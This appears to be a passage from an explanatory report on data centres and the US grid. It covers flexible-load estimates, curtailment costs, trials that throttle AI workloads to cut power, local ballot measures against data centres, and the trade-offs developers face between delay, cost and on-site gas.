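In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much flexible load the existing US grid could serve. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas that cover about 95% of the country's peak load. They added a constant new load to each area and cut it whenever total demand would have exceeded the area's past summer or winter peak. They then increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity it would otherwise have used.

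| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load the grid could serve |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1.0% | 126 GW |

For a 100 MW data centre that runs all year, a 0.25% cut in electricity use is 2,190 megawatt-hours, the same as switching off completely for about 22 hours. In the study, the cuts are spread over about 85 hours a year, so the average cut is about a quarter of the data centre's demand. The average interruption lasts 1.7 hours.

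The 76 GW figure is an upper estimate of what the grid could connect today. Norris and colleagues assumed that an area can meet its past peak at any time. PJM can't be sure of that, since its latest auction fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target. Some power plants also close for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low. The estimate also leaves out transmission limits, so a region with plenty of spare power might have none at the substation where a developer wants to build. Norris and colleagues present the result as a first estimate of the potential, not as a substitute for grid studies.

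If data centres use the spare capacity in quiet hours, electric cars can't also charge then without new supply, and a failed plant becomes harder to replace. Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, modelled three US regions and found that flexible data centres lowered costs in all of them, but the effect on emissions depended on the power mix. Moving demand to quieter hours helped wind and solar farms where there were many of them, and could raise emissions where it let coal plants run more.

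Data centre companies have mostly objected to compulsory curtailment. When PJM suggested in August 2025 that some new large loads might have to accept interruptible service, the industry called the idea discriminatory, and PJM dropped the compulsory part. A company that has promised its customers almost uninterrupted service can't easily accept 85 hours of cuts unless it can choose which work to stop.

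### What can pause, and what it costs

Operators can pause training, experiments, the generation of data for future models and overnight document processing. They can't delay a chatbot or coding agent while a user is waiting, but they may be able to send some requests to a data centre in another region, provided it has spare accelerators.

Operators can slow the chips instead of stopping a job completely, and power use usually falls by a larger percentage than speed. In a training run, they need to slow all the chips together.

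If the data centre earns $11.6 million per MW a year and loses revenue in proportion to its power, a 0.25% cut costs it $29,000 per MW a year. In the earlier example, a year's delay in opening cost $2.3 million per MW in profit. If accepting such cuts let the developer open a year sooner, it would gain about 80 times what it lost each year from the cuts. The loss could be higher if a cut made the developer break a contract, or if a winter storm kept the power down for days. It could be lower if batteries covered the average interruption.

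Field trials show the basic method works. Colangelo and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested software from Emerald AI on 256 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Users had labelled each job by how much delay it could tolerate. On a hot day in May 2025, the software slowed or paused the flexible jobs and reduced the cluster's power by 25% for three hours, while the most important jobs kept their normal speed.

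The cluster drew a few hundred kilowatts at most, so the trial doesn't prove that a 1 GW campus could do the same every time a grid operator asked. A campus that runs one huge training job or mostly serves live users would have fewer jobs it could cut back. Google has come closer to doing this in normal operation. It reduced machine-learning work during three grid events in a 2024 pilot with a Nebraska utility, and has since signed agreements with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee.

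A utility can rely on a data centre's flexibility only if a contract requires it and meters confirm it. Otherwise, planners still have to build enough capacity for times when the operator refuses to reduce demand.

### Votes against data centres

Many communities would rather block data centres than negotiate how they should pay. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the measures were in ten states. They included bans, megawatt limits and votes on the zoning of particular sites, the types that Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracks.

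Voters' concerns included energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also lists pollution, which Black environmental organisers have campaigned against for years.

The result overstates national opposition, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. A University of Pennsylvania survey from the summer is a better guide. It found that 61% of American adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

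The election could change Texas's policy on data centres. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a pause on them until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants the state to end its sales tax exemption for data centres, an exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

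A local ban can protect a town from noise, traffic and pollution, but it does little for the town's electricity bills if the developer moves to the next county. In PJM, even a data centre in another state can raise the capacity price that the town's customers pay. The town also gives up tax revenue from the project. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that data centres supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five established markets. For a county at the upper end, turning away the next project could mean higher property taxes or fewer public services.

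### Delay matters more than price

Developers argue that strict rules will drive them to other states or to their own gas plants. The examples suggest that this depends on whether a rule costs them money or time. For each megawatt:

| | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Repaying grid investment in 12 years instead of 40 | $140,000 in the first year |
| Accepting cuts of 0.25% | $29,000 a year |
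| Using on-site gas instead of grid power | $860,000 a year |
| Opening a year late | $2.3 million in lost profit |

A developer might well spend $860,000 per MW on gas power to avoid a year of studies, though not to avoid a $140,000 charge. On-site plants usually emit more local pollution, and a data centre that leaves the grid no longer helps to pay for it. A slow process can therefore hurt the ratepayers it was supposed to protect, even if every step is reasonable.

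Collateral is a heavier burden for smaller companies. Ten years of minimum payments for the 500 MW data centre come to about $890 million. A hyperscaler can back that with its own credit, but a neocloud may need a bank guarantee, which reduces how much it can borrow for chips. Strict collateral rules could therefore leave more of the market to the largest companies. But neoclouds are also the customers most likely to fail, so exempting them would remove the protection where the utility needs it most.

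The case for charging data centres the full cost is strong because households can't refuse the risk and don't share the profits. Regulators could set firm financial terms and still give a quick answer to any developer that accepts them. FERC's proposed 60-to-90-day limit on studies would help, but the data centre would still need the lines and power plants the study found missing.
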